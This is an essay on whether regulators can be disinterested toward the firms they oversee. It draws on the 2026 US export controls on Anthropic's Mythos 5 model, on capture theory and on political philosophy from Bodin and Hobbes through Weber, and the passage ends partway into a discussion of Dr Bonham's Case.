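# Can a regulator stay disinterested while overseeing the firms it governs?

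## What a disinterested regulator is

A disinterested regulator is a public authority with nothing of its own to gain or lose from its decisions about the firms it oversees. It may still care a great deal about getting those decisions right. People have long questioned whether any authority can meet this standard, since every authority employs people with careers, runs on a budget and belongs to a state with its own aims. The question now applies to regulators of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because governments have begun to decide which models these companies may release.

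In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the San Francisco AI company Anthropic. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and Fable 5 is a less powerful version of it. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by switching both off for everyone. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the controls followed warnings from Amazon and other companies that users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get round their safeguards. Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had found the safeguards adequate for "certain trusted partners", and more than 100 US institutions could use Mythos 5. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley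 and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the department had cleared the way for both models to return.

Anyone making such a decision could have a stake in it. The official might own shares in the company or in a rival, or hope to work for one of them later. The department might have a duty to help the industry grow. The state might be a shareholder, want the model for its armed forces, or fear that a delay would help China. Such a stake gives whoever loses a reason to doubt the decision, even if the decision is right.

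### Disinterest, impartiality and independence

Disinterest, impartiality and independence are different qualities, but people often treat them as one. The OECD's *Creating a Culture of Independence*, a guide that draws on the experience of more than 80 regulators, for example, recommends behaviour that is "objective, impartial, consistent and free from conflict of interest – in other words, independent". Disinterest concerns what the regulator stands to gain or lose. Impartiality means giving each side's case the weight it merits, whether or not the regulator has a stake. Independence is protection from another's control over appointment, removal, budget or decisions.

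An agency whose head no minister can dismiss, and whose money comes from fees on the firms it supervises, is independent of the government. But it is not disinterested, because it loses fees when a firm moves to another supervisor. The US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings banks, had such an interest. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor Kwak (2014) calls it perhaps the worst offender among bank regulators in the years before 2008, because it seemed to court fee-paying "customers" by promising lax supervision. It even let one lender, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to look sounder than it was.

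A regulator can also be disinterested without being impartial. Kwak cites two legal scholars, Rachlinski and Farina, for the view that people who seek work at an environmental agency probably hold strong opinions about environmental regulation. An inspector with such opinions may draw the same salary whatever she decides and still come to a company's evidence with her mind made up. (Other scholars whom Kwak cites think agency staff are motivated more by their careers, wanting to do good work and professional norms than by ideology.) Conversely, an arbitrator who owns shares in one of the parties may weigh the case fairly, but nobody else can tell. Conflict-of-interest rules have good reason to concentrate on stakes, because a disclosure form can reveal a shareholding but not whether someone is fair-minded.

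A regulator's independence in law can differ from its independence in practice. *The independence of regulatory authorities*, which covers regulators in European countries, finds that formal independence does not always bring actual independence, and that some regulators are independent in practice without being formally so. Risk & Regulation's *Are regulators the new men in black* points out that a regulator inside a ministry can even be more independent than one outside it. An official whom a minister can dismiss at any time can still be disinterested and fair, at least until the minister wants a particular decision.

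### Whose interest?

Officials have interests in their careers, money and esteem, and money is the easiest to deal with. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to run the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models (then CAISI, now CAISSI). He lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that White House officials had been worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Giving up equity removes a financial stake, but the friendships, professional standing and possibility of going back remain. The movement of staff between regulators and regulated firms, known as the revolving door, can be heavy. Kwak counts 148 former employees of US financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between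 2009 and the middle of 2010.

Even an official with no shares and no ambitions works for an agency that has its own budget, mission and reputation to protect. The OTS shows how budget concerns can influence an agency. Its mission also gives an agency a stake when the law sets a dual mandate, which is a duty to police an industry while also promoting it or earning money from it. An agency can pursue both aims even without such a law. When the Commerce Department eased the controls on Mythos, its spokesman said that it had worked to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". Concern for its reputation may instead make an agency more cautious, since the public is more likely to notice a disaster that followed an approval than a useful product that never appeared.

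A state can have an interest in the firms it regulates through revenue, ownership, military use and rivalry with other states. Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026) recalls that in 2025 the US government converted $11.1 billion of subsidies into a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel. By June 2026 senior officials were considering stakes in AI companies too. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, Lutnick, whom President Trump had also put in charge of the export controls on Anthropic, wanted any such equity to go into a type of sovereign wealth fund. In July, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake for the government. According to Thubron, Anthropic took no part in the talks about equity. If the state came to own part of OpenAI alone, it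 would be ruling on Anthropic's models while owning part of a leading competitor.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public hold half of each large AI firm, with seats on the board, so that it can stop what is harmful as well as share the gains. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, in CNA's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, objects that a government with shares would care less about the public interest and more about "ensuring that its investment pays off". Both may be right, since board seats would give the state more power to halt a dangerous product, but the state would lose money on its shares if it did so.

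A government can have an interest in an AI company without owning shares in it, because it may want to use the company's models for military purposes or keep the company ahead of foreign rivals. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin* (Wingrove and Metz) recounts that the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after contract talks broke down over the limits the company sought on military use of its models. Anthropic sued. *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (Gold, 2026) adds that the administration had until then mostly left AI companies alone to keep them ahead of Chinese competitors. The government therefore had a motive to restrict Anthropic because of the dispute and a motive to leave it alone because of the competition with China, so one cannot infer the release decision from these interests. Appointing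 an official with no investments would not have removed them, since they belong to the government.

### Capture by the industry

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry causes its regulator to make a lasting shift away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss tightened the term in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They require that the shift be consistent or repeated and that it come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

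Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or with a completely new regime. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. The distinction depends on results, so an agency whose staff think only of pleasing the industry could still count as weakly captured if some public benefit survived. They suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common, which would be a reason to repair most systems rather than abolish them.

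Capture can make rules heavier or lighter. The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 theory started much of the modern debate, described industries that obtain rules to keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. In AI, firms might keep newcomers out through a licence that only the current leaders could afford, or weaken the rules through a safety test too easy for any model to fail.

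An industry can influence its regulators without bribes or job offers, through a shared outlook, which Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as their own group, people with higher status, and people in their social circle. In one experiment he cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. In another, players offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars", effectively at random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. One visitor, who worked for the existing bank regulator, told an executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive mistook him for a member of the new team.

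None of this proves that supervisors decided any case differently because of whom they knew. Kwak (2016) concedes this in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, noting that regulatory decisions have too many causes at once and that data on regulators' social lives are hard to find. Carpenter and Moss would count a shared outlook as capture only if firms had deliberately fostered it for private gain and it had harmed the public. Still, the idea exposes a gap in the usual safeguards, because a regulator can lose impartiality without having any stake, and rules about shares or future jobs would not catch this.

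### Capture by the government of the day

Besides industry, governments and politicians have powerful incentives to capture a regulator, according to The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016). Political capture means bending a regulator's decisions to the interest of the government of the day. It differs from ordinary democratic control, in which a government can legitimately change the law in the open, for all firms. An example of political capture is a minister having a licence refused because the applicant criticised him.

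Precautions against industry capture are harder to distinguish from political capture in practice. The reported facts of Burns's departure fit either reading. It could be a precaution against industry capture, since he had worked for two of the companies whose models he would test. It could equally be political capture, since the White House was worried about ties to the one company it was fighting.

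Protecting a regulator from either industry or politicians can leave it more exposed to the other. Carpenter and Moss observe that corrosion inside an agency often follows from its greater independence from the legislature, because industry has more room to influence it when fewer politicians are watching. But bringing the agency closer to elected politicians makes it easier for them to use.

### How to tell whether capture has happened

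Carpenter and Moss ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

1. an account of the public interest that is definite enough for others to challenge and, if it is wrong, to refute;
2. a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action by the industry, with intent, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Accusers most often leave out the third. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, because the commission would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. As Carpenter and Moss say, it proves only that one observer, who may have had a stake in the matter, predicted capture.

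A decision that pleases the industry is weak evidence of capture, because every rule leaves somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a US workplace standard for cotton dust. Once large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. He may be right, but the firms could also have stopped because of inertia, broad public support for the rule, or the difficulty of changing American law. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* adds laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence to the possible causes of a policy that favours one interest.

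A regulator's decision can also look like a favour to a firm when it reflects honest disagreement about policy or law. In the 1990s a customer sued Citibank over late fees on credit cards. During the case, the national banks' regulator proposed a rule that classed such fees as interest, which made them subject only to the law of South Dakota, where the bank's card business was based. Twenty-five states backed the customer, while fifteen states and the bankers' association joined the regulator in backing the bank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Kwak, who is critical of the policy, accepts that one could defend it as a way to make credit cheaper, and that the regulator may have read the statute that way.

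On this test, the release of Mythos 5 does not qualify as capture by Anthropic. Semafor describes intense daily talks between the company and the government, but these show little more than contact. Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decision departed from a sound view of public safety. The original ban is also hard to explain as capture by Anthropic, since the company protested that the same standard would stop new releases across the industry. None of this rules out influence from politics or from the other companies, whose warnings came first.

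The test will miss some real cases, as its inventors acknowledge, because improper influence seldom leaves good records. That seems acceptable when a scholar is accusing a particular agency. But a legislature designing a new agency can guard against capture where the conditions for it are present, without waiting for proof.

### Information asymmetry

One of those conditions is information asymmetry, which means that a firm knows more about its own costs, products and risks than the regulator does. Every regulator faces some of it, but the gap is large in frontier AI because the developer trains the model, runs the first tests and holds the results, and because most of the people who could interpret those results work for a developer. A bridge inspector can learn the trade at an engineering school, but someone who has trained a frontier model almost certainly did so at one of a few companies.

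The Mythos affair shows how a regulator can depend on companies for information. In April 2026, Anthropic itself warned that the model was too risky to distribute widely because of its ability to find vulnerabilities, and the later warnings about jailbreaks came from other companies. The Commerce Department's centre had evaluated unreleased models by then, but under voluntary agreements with the developers.

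Before the 2008 crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks use their own internal models to calculate their net capital, the cushion they held against losses. It gained new oversight powers in exchange but, Kwak writes, left them essentially unused. Ignorance can also have the same effect as a bribe, even when officials have no stake in the outcome. Kwak describes two ways this can happen: an agency acting in good faith may rely on firms' information because it cannot check it, or firms may overwhelm the agency with complicated submissions.

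The obvious cure is to get closer to the industry by hiring its people and talking to its engineers. Reiss (2014) defends such closeness against critics who see capture in every friendly relationship, and argues that the label hides what regulators gain from it. Her argument is strong in a field where regulators who keep their distance mostly lack knowledge of the industry. But the people who bring that knowledge also bring the outlook and friendships that Kwak worries about, and sometimes they own shares in the firms. Evidence on whether a regulator can gain the knowledge without these influences comes from political theory, court rulings, economic models, experiments, statistics, case histories, comparisons of institutional designs and the short record of AI oversight.

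## Political theory on undivided authority and impartial judgment

The French jurist Jean Bodin, in *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), argued that a state can have only one sovereign, or highest legal authority. Both treated officials as agents who use the sovereign's power on its behalf, so their argument does not directly support putting a single regulator in complete charge of an industry. They also asked whether someone in authority can judge fairly when he has something to gain, and their answers are hard to reconcile with the unlimited power they gave the sovereign. Later writers hoped to get fair judgment from divided government or from a salaried civil service.

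### Bodin on sovereignty

Bodin wrote during the French Wars of Religion, which began in 1562 and left France without settled peace for about thirty years. He concluded that only an authority that everyone had to obey could end such conflicts. He defined sovereignty as the "absolute and perpetual power vested in a commonwealth".

In Bodin's definition of sovereignty, "perpetual" means that the holder has not merely been lent the power. A people can give someone complete control of the state for a fixed term, but he becomes a subject again when the term ends, which shows that he was their agent. Bodin therefore denies that Roman dictators or the regents of kingdoms were sovereign, however much power they had in office. "Absolute" means that no other human being can command the sovereign, who makes law without needing anyone's consent. A prince who needs a superior's consent is a subject, and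 one who needs an equal's consent shares his sovereignty. If he needs the consent of his inferiors, they are the real sovereign.

Bodin's absolute sovereign must still obey divine and natural law, keep his just agreements with his subjects, and leave their property alone unless he has good cause to take it. However, no one on earth may judge whether he has respected these limits, and no subject may enforce them by disobeying.

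Bodin identifies a state's sovereign by the powers that nobody else can hold. The chief one is making law for everybody, and he thinks it includes the rest, such as declaring war, appointing the great officers of state, hearing final appeals and levying taxes. Trying cases, punishing offenders and appointing minor officials are not marks of sovereignty, because subjects do these things too. A magistrate who issues binding orders is not sovereign either, since his orders apply only within his jurisdiction and must not conflict with the sovereign's laws. A regulator that licenses, inspects and fines firms, and writes detailed rules under a statute, has much the same powers as Bodin's magistrate.

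Bodin argues mainly against admirers of mixed constitutions, who followed the Greek historian Polybius in thinking that Rome had combined monarchy, aristocracy and democracy. He answers them by asking who could overrule whom. The Roman consuls, supposedly the monarchical element, could not make law, declare war or spend public money. The Senate's decisions had no force without the assent of the people or their tribunes. He concludes that Rome was a democracy with powerful officials. He also classes Venice as an aristocracy, because everyone from the Doge down depended on a Great Council of nobles.

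Bodin then imagines a state that divides sovereignty. The people appoint officials and control spending, the nobles make laws and decide on war, and a supreme magistrate receives everyone's allegiance and hears final appeals. Bodin thinks this could not last. The nobles could forbid anyone to swear allegiance without their consent, and the magistrate could forbid anyone to obey the nobles. Only "an appeal to arms" could settle who was in charge. He cites Denmark, which he says had known no secure peace since its king began sharing power with the nobility.

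Bodin's argument depends on treating the nobles' share, the power to make law, as the power to command or forbid anything. Whoever has that power can cancel everyone else's powers. If the nobles could legislate only on certain subjects, the law about allegiance would be invalid. Bodin has shown that two bodies cannot both have unlimited power to legislate, but not that every state must contain a body with such power. His evidence from Denmark is also weak, because France, which he considered an undivided monarchy, was having a civil war of its own.

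### Hobbes and the regress argument

In *Leviathan*, published just after the English Civil War, Hobbes argues that people with no common power over them live in a condition of war, and that they escape it by authorising a sovereign, either one person or an assembly, to act for them all. In chapter 18 he lists the sovereign's rights and argues that each is useless without the others. A sovereign who gives up the army cannot enforce his judges' rulings, and one who gives up the power to tax cannot pay an army. Hobbes blames the civil war on a widespread belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons each held part of the sovereign power. In chapter 29 he writes that "powers divided mutually destroy each other", and compares mixed government to a man with another man growing out of each side.

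That government's powers depend on one another shows that whoever holds them must cooperate, but it does not show that they will fail to. A parliament that votes money for one year at a time leaves the king with an army for as long as he can persuade it to pay. Hobbes has a better argument about what happens when cooperation breaks down. Also in chapter 29, he attacks the opinion that the sovereign is subject to the civil law. This opinion, he says, puts a judge above the sovereign, and then for the same reason another judge above that one, and so on without end. Commentators call this the regress argument:

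1. Suppose that a ruler's power has limits.
2. The ruler and his subjects will sometimes disagree about whether he has exceeded them, so somebody must judge.
3. If the ruler himself is the judge, the limits do not restrain him. If somebody else can overrule him, that person has authority over him.
4. This new judge's power is either limited or unlimited. If it is limited, people can disagree about its limits too, and they need a further judge.
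5. The series must stop somewhere, or the dispute will never end peacefully.
6. Some judge must therefore be final and unlimited, and that judge is the sovereign.

Hobbes cared so much because of step 5. In chapter 18 he says that if subjects accuse the sovereign of breaking an agreement and the sovereign denies it, there is no judge to decide between them and the matter returns "to the sword again". If the argument works, a constitution that limits everybody is an illusion, and a state that claims to have one either contains a hidden sovereign or will be at war when a serious dispute comes.

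### Replies to the regress argument

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart challenged both the third and sixth steps. He was criticizing a later version of the theory, by the jurist John Austin, in which all law consists of a sovereign's commands. Hart points out that having limited power is different from being under someone's orders. A person who makes a will with too few witnesses has not disobeyed anybody, but the will has no effect because the rules that give people the power to make wills also set out how to do it. Similarly, the rules that create a legislature can limit what it may enact without giving it a superior, and a statute outside those limits is not law.

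A follower of Hobbes will answer that somebody must still decide whether a statute was within the rules, and that whoever decides last has the real power. Hart replies by comparing a supreme court with the scorer in a game. Once a game has an official scorer, his rulings are final, but the scoring rule still exists and he can still get it wrong. If the rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, they would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". A judge whose rulings are final can therefore still have limited power. For example, a court that has the last word on every case brought before it may have no power to levy a tax or raise an army.

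Hart admits that this works only up to a point. If a scorer ignores the rule often enough and everyone goes along with him, they are no longer playing the original game. The limits on a final judge hold because enough other people, especially other officials, accept them. Hobbes would expect this acceptance to fail in the worst quarrels, when people need it most, and logic alone cannot prove him wrong.

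John Locke answers in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that the people are the final judge. Rulers hold power on trust, and if they refuse to accept the people's judgment that they have broken it, the people may resort to armed resistance, which he calls an "appeal to heaven". This stops the regress without giving unlimited power to any part of the government. But Locke also concedes a good deal to Hobbes, since the last resort is again force. He argues in defence that people put up with many wrongs before they rebel, and that a ruler who knows they may resist has a reason not to provoke them.

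Jean Hampton argued in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986) that Hobbes cannot avoid something like Locke's position. In Hobbes's theory, subjects keep the right to defend their own lives, even against the sovereign, and each must judge when his life is in danger. If enough subjects decide that their lives are in danger, the sovereign loses the obedience on which his power rests. The regress of judges therefore ends with the subjects, although Hobbes wanted it to end with the ruler.

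In *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), Gregory Kavka also starts from premises close to Hobbes's but defends a state with limited and divided powers. People who fear civil war enough to create a government have the same reason to settle disputes between its branches by bargaining. History gives some support to each side. The United States has divided its highest powers since 1789, far longer than Hobbes would have predicted, but it also fought a civil war that involved the rival claims of the states and the Union. Dividing power risks deadlock and conflict but does not make either inevitable.

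### Hobbes's rule against interested judges

The regress argument implies that there must be a final judge, but not that this judge will be fair. Hobbes set demanding standards for judges in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, among his laws of nature, which are rules that people can work out by reason and must follow if they want peace. The eleventh requires a judge to deal equally between the parties. The seventeenth, according to *Iudex in propria causa an historical excursus*, turns the legal maxim against judging one's own cause into a law of nature. Hobbes's first reason for it is that we presume everyone to act for his own benefit. His second is that, even if one party were perfectly fair, the opponent would have an equal claim to be the judge, so the quarrel would continue.

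Hobbes's eighteenth law extends the rule to outsiders with a stake. No one should arbitrate who will get more profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory than from the other's. Such a person has taken "a bribe", even if he could not avoid it, and nobody has a duty to trust him. This comes very close to defining disinterest and is broader than most modern rules on conflicts of interest, because "honour" and "pleasure" would cover an official's reputation and friendships as well as his shares. Hobbes objects that the losing party has no reason to accept an interested judge's decision, so the judge cannot settle the dispute. He does not claim that such a judge always decides wrongly.

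By this standard the sovereign is a very bad judge, since he decides disputes about his own taxes, powers and safety. Hobbes replies that the subjects have authorised everything the sovereign does, so anyone who complains of an injury from him is complaining about his own act. The sovereign may act inequitably, for which he answers to God, but he cannot do his subjects an injustice. This explains why Hobbes thinks a subject has no right to complain, but it gives no reason to expect the sovereign to decide fairly.

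Hobbes applied the standard to everybody below the sovereign. In chapter 21 he allows a subject to sue the sovereign over a debt, a piece of land or a penalty under an existing law, before judges the sovereign has appointed. In chapter 23 he says a defendant should be able to reject a judge whose interest makes him suspect. But no court can hear a case against the sovereign when he acts by virtue of his power alone.

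Hobbes relied on the sovereign's self-interest. In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, he says that anyone who governs also has a private life, and will usually put the interests of his family and friends first when they conflict with the public interest. The best government is therefore the one in which the two interests are closest, which Hobbes thinks is monarchy, because no king can be rich, glorious or safe if his subjects are poor, despised or too weak to fight. A corrupt member of an assembly, by contrast, may gain more from treacherous advice or a civil war than from general prosperity.

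Hobbes's monarch has a bigger stake in the kingdom than anyone else, so he is not disinterested. Hobbes hopes that this stake will lead the king to govern well, and for some decisions, such as whether to start a ruinous war, it might. But a king's interest in the total wealth of his kingdom does not help him decide which of two subjects should have a disputed field, and he may profit most by taking it himself. Hobbes concedes that a king can strip a subject of everything to enrich a favourite, which he calls a great and inevitable inconvenience. His only reply is that assemblies have more favourites to enrich. Also, if passion usually defeats reason, as Hobbes says in the same chapter, a king will often ignore his long-term interest even when it matches the public's.

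Locke says an absolute ruler will provide laws and judges to stop his subjects from harming one another, just as a farmer stops his animals from fighting because they work for his profit. This protects the animals from each other but not from the farmer. Similarly, an agency that earns money from an industry has a reason to keep the industry healthy and settle disputes between firms, but that income gives it much less reason to protect people whom the firms harm.

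Bodin was more cautious than Hobbes about letting the sovereign judge. He spends a chapter on whether a prince should hear cases in person, and decides that he generally should not. He argues that nobody can correct a prince's mistake, whereas a magistrate's can be appealed. He adds that a king must not judge where he is a party, which he always is in cases of treason. When William Poyet, the Chancellor of France, faced a treason charge, the king stayed away from the trial, and after Poyet had rejected all the judges of Paris, the king had two judges chosen from every high court in the country. Bodin thinks the king should also have kept out of a lawsuit in which Charles, Duke of Bourbon, claimed lands from him and the regent. According to a witness, the king's answer in that dispute drove the duke to rebel.

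Fairness was only part of Bodin's reason. He also advises kings to hand out honours and pensions themselves and leave fines and punishments to magistrates, so that people who gain will love the king and people who lose will hate the judges. The practice may well have produced fairer trials, but Bodin's advice shows that a ruler can also have selfish reasons for leaving decisions to others. A modern government may likewise be glad to have an independent agency take the blame for an unpopular decision.

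### Setting interests against each other

Locke agreed with Hobbes that people judge badly in their own cases, and used this against absolute monarchy. In section 13 of the *Second Treatise* he accepts that self-love makes people favour themselves and their friends, and that government is the proper remedy. But he argues that because "absolute monarchs are but men", letting one man who commands a multitude judge his own case is no improvement on life without government, where everyone does so.

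Locke says in section 125 of the Second Treatise that people without government lack "a known and indifferent judge", where "indifferent" has its old meaning of unbiased. In sections 90 to 93, he says that two people live together in a civil society if they have a common judge to whom both can appeal. The subjects of an absolute monarch can appeal to him against one another, but they can't appeal to anyone against him. They are therefore still in the state of nature in relation to him, and worse off than before because he has an army. Locke wanted laws to come from an assembly whose members would then have to live under them, and he warned against letting the same people make the laws and carry them out. He says much less about how to find an indifferent judge, and does not treat the courts as a separate branch of government.

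In Book XI, chapter 6 of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argues that there is no liberty where one person or body holds more than one of the powers to make laws, execute them and judge cases. A monarch who both makes and executes laws may pass tyrannical ones in order to execute them tyrannically. A judge who could also legislate would have arbitrary control over people's lives, and one who held executive power could behave like an oppressor. Montesquieu also distrusted permanent judges. He preferred to draw judges from the people for part of the year, and to let the accused in serious cases reject so many that those who remained would seem to be his own choice.

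Montesquieu also answered the fear of deadlock. Two legislative chambers and an executive that can all block one another ought to come to a standstill, he says, but events force them to move, so they must move together. This is at least as plausible as Bodin's prediction of war, although Montesquieu offers little proof. Separating powers in this way stops one body from writing a rule with a particular victim in mind and then judging him by it, but it does not remove anybody's interest in the outcome.

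James Madison doubted that a disinterested judge was available. In a letter to George Washington of April 1787, he wrote that republics had not yet found a "disinterested & dispassionate umpire" between the different interests in a state. He hoped that the new national government could be that umpire for the states by vetoing their laws, but the Constitutional Convention rejected the veto. In *Federalist* 10, published that November, he argued that much legislation is a kind of judging by people who are parties to the case. Creditors and debtors both vote on laws about debt, and manufacturers and landowners both vote on tariffs. He saw no use in relying on wise statesmen to balance these claims, because "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". He thought a large republic would do better, since it would contain so many interests that no single one could easily form a majority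 and oppress the rest.

*Federalist* 51 (1788) applies similar reasoning inside the government. Each branch needs the constitutional means to resist the others, and its members need personal motives to use them. Each branch should therefore have as little control as possible over the appointment and pay of the others' members. Madison also considers protecting minorities through an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary monarch. He rejects this as unreliable protection because such an authority might side with an unjust majority or turn against both groups.

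This objection applies to any attempt to prevent bias by making a regulator as independent as possible. Madison's alternative, however, works only when interests are opposed. Two branches controlled by the same party, or two agencies that both want an industry's goodwill, have little reason to restrain each other.

### Hegel's civil servants and their critics

G. W. F. Hegel thought that a state could create a group of people with no private stake in its decisions. In *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1821), he calls civil servants the "universal class" because they work for the general interest of society, while farmers and businessmen work for themselves. He says in section 205 that civil servants need either private wealth or a state salary, so that they don't have to earn a living in the market and can satisfy their own interest by serving everyone's.

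In sections 287 to 297, Hegel describes officials who get their posts by proving their knowledge and ability, not by birth or purchase. A secure income frees them from dependence on anyone who might want a favour. Their education and the habits of the job make them dispassionate, and in a large state family ties and private hatreds carry less weight. Hegel thought that officials of good character still needed oversight. Superiors must hold them to account from above, and local communities and corporations (self-governing associations of people in the same trade) must do so from below. Otherwise, he feared, officials might use their education and skill to dominate everyone else.

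Karl Marx responded to these paragraphs in his *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, written in 1843 but unpublished in his lifetime. He argued that the bureaucracy has interests of its own. The individual official turns the state's purpose into his private purpose of chasing promotion and making a career, and officials together treat the state as their property and protect it through secrecy. Marx had little faith in Hegel's check from above, because the superiors belong to the same hierarchy. They rely on their subordinates for the details, while the subordinates rely on them for the general view, so each misleads the other. He also mocked the entrance examination as a baptism that turns ordinary knowledge into holy knowledge.

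Marx makes these claims to criticise a theory and gives little evidence about actual offices. He also says less against Hegel's check from below, which does not depend on the goodwill of other officials. But he identifies an interest that a salary cannot remove and may even create. An official who depends on the state for his income and promotion has a reason to please whoever decides on promotions, and to want his department to grow. Such an interest favoured the industry at the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees, and would favour the government of the day in a department that depends on a minister's approval.

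The sociologist Max Weber adopted much of Hegel's account but not its praise. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he describes the modern official as a trained expert with a salary, a career and fixed duties, who does not own his office and applies general rules "without hatred or passion". Weber regarded this as the most efficient way to run a large organisation, and thought its impersonality helped people get equal treatment. His description is an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model to compare with real offices, so it is not evidence that real officials behave this way.

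Weber also thought that expertise gives officials power over the politicians who are supposed to direct them. The elected minister is a dilettante by comparison, and officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret. The exception, in his view, is that private businesses know more than the bureaucracy in their own field, because a firm that gets its facts wrong loses money and may go under, while an official whose statistics are wrong faces no such consequence. A regulator may therefore know far more than the legislature that oversees it but far less than the firms it oversees, which makes it easier for firms to influence the regulator without politicians noticing.

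In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Weber says that an official's honour lies in carrying out an order conscientiously, as if he agreed with it, even when his superiors have insisted on it over his objections. Weber expected elected politicians to take personal responsibility for such orders. The official's ethic offers some protection against bribery and favouritism but little against a government that wants to use him for its own ends, so a disinterested official can still be an instrument of political capture.

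### Regulators as holders of delegated power

A regulator is not sovereign, because a legislature grants its powers and can change or abolish them, and courts can usually overturn its decisions. Bodin would put it in the same position as every other official, since he sees no difference in this respect between the highest officer of state and the lowest. Hobbes says in chapter 22 that the sovereign always limits the power of a subordinate public body. The regress argument, whether or not it is sound, therefore stops well above the regulator.

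Having several regulators does not divide sovereignty, any more than having several courts does, because a court or the legislature can settle the matter without anyone resorting to force when two regulators give a firm contradictory orders. One can therefore agree with Bodin and Hobbes that sovereignty is indivisible and still want five agencies to oversee the banks. The case for a single regulator has to rest on practical advantages, such as consistent decisions, pooled expertise and clear responsibility, and one can find out only from experience how large these are.

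Bodin himself advised kings to have two or three deputies of equal standing rather than a single powerful one, because each would watch the others and expose their actions. He lists rulers who had entrusted everything to one man, among them the emperor Tiberius, who trusted Sejanus, and the Frankish king Childeric, who lost his throne to Pepin. The advice has some relevance to regulation, since a firm would find it harder to win over several agencies that report on one another. But Bodin was trying to protect the king, not his subjects. Deputies who compete for a ruler's favour may be easier for him to control, so the same arrangement can make industry capture less likely and political capture more likely.

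Undivided sovereignty is also compatible with secure jobs for officials. Bodin distinguishes a commission, which the ruler can end whenever he likes, from an office, which the law creates. He compares a commission to a loan that the lender can call in at any time, and an office to a lease that the owner cannot end early. He notes that French royal letters of appointment still included the phrase that an officer served at the king's pleasure, but it had had no practical effect since an ordinance of Louis XI. The sovereign loses no authority, because he can always change the law, but he has to do so openly and for every holder of the office, which is harder than quietly dismissing one person for an unwelcome decision.

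Secure tenure helps less when the state has something to gain, as when it owns part of a firm or wants what the firm makes. Bodin warns that a sovereign who takes sides among his subjects "abdicates his role of sovereign judge and becomes merely party leader". He had civil war in mind, but the same difficulty arises when the state is a party to a peaceful dispute, because every official who might judge it gets his power from the state. Choosing judges from every court in France, as the king did to try Poyet, made it harder for him to pick people who would convict, but the judges still owed their power to him.

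## Court rulings on officials with a stake in their decisions

Lawyers express Hobbes's rule against interested judges as *nemo iudex in causa sua* ("no one may be judge in his own cause"). Since the seventeenth century, judges have used it to overturn decisions by many kinds of officials, including regulators. They have been strict about officials' financial interests and about competitors who sit on licensing boards, but much more lenient with agencies that both investigate and judge. American and European courts now take nearly opposite positions on whether a regulator may depend on the government.

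### Fines and fees

Thomas Bonham, a doctor with a Cambridge degree, practised in London without a licence from the College of Physicians. The College fined him in 1606, and when he carried on, its officers had him jailed. Bonham sued for false imprisonment. By statute the College kept half of every fine for unlicensed practice, and the Crown took the rest. In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), Chief Justice Edward Coke held that the College's censors could not be judges, ministers and parties at once, since they passed sentence, issued summonses and shared in the fines.

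Coke also wrote that the common law could void an Act of Parliament that was "against common right and reason". Scholars still disagree about whether he was claiming a power to strike down statutes or only to read them narrowly. English courts did not later strike down statutes, so Parliament could still make someone judge in his own cause if it did so clearly. Coke had other grounds for his decision, including that the College could imprison doctors for bad practice but not for practising without a licence.

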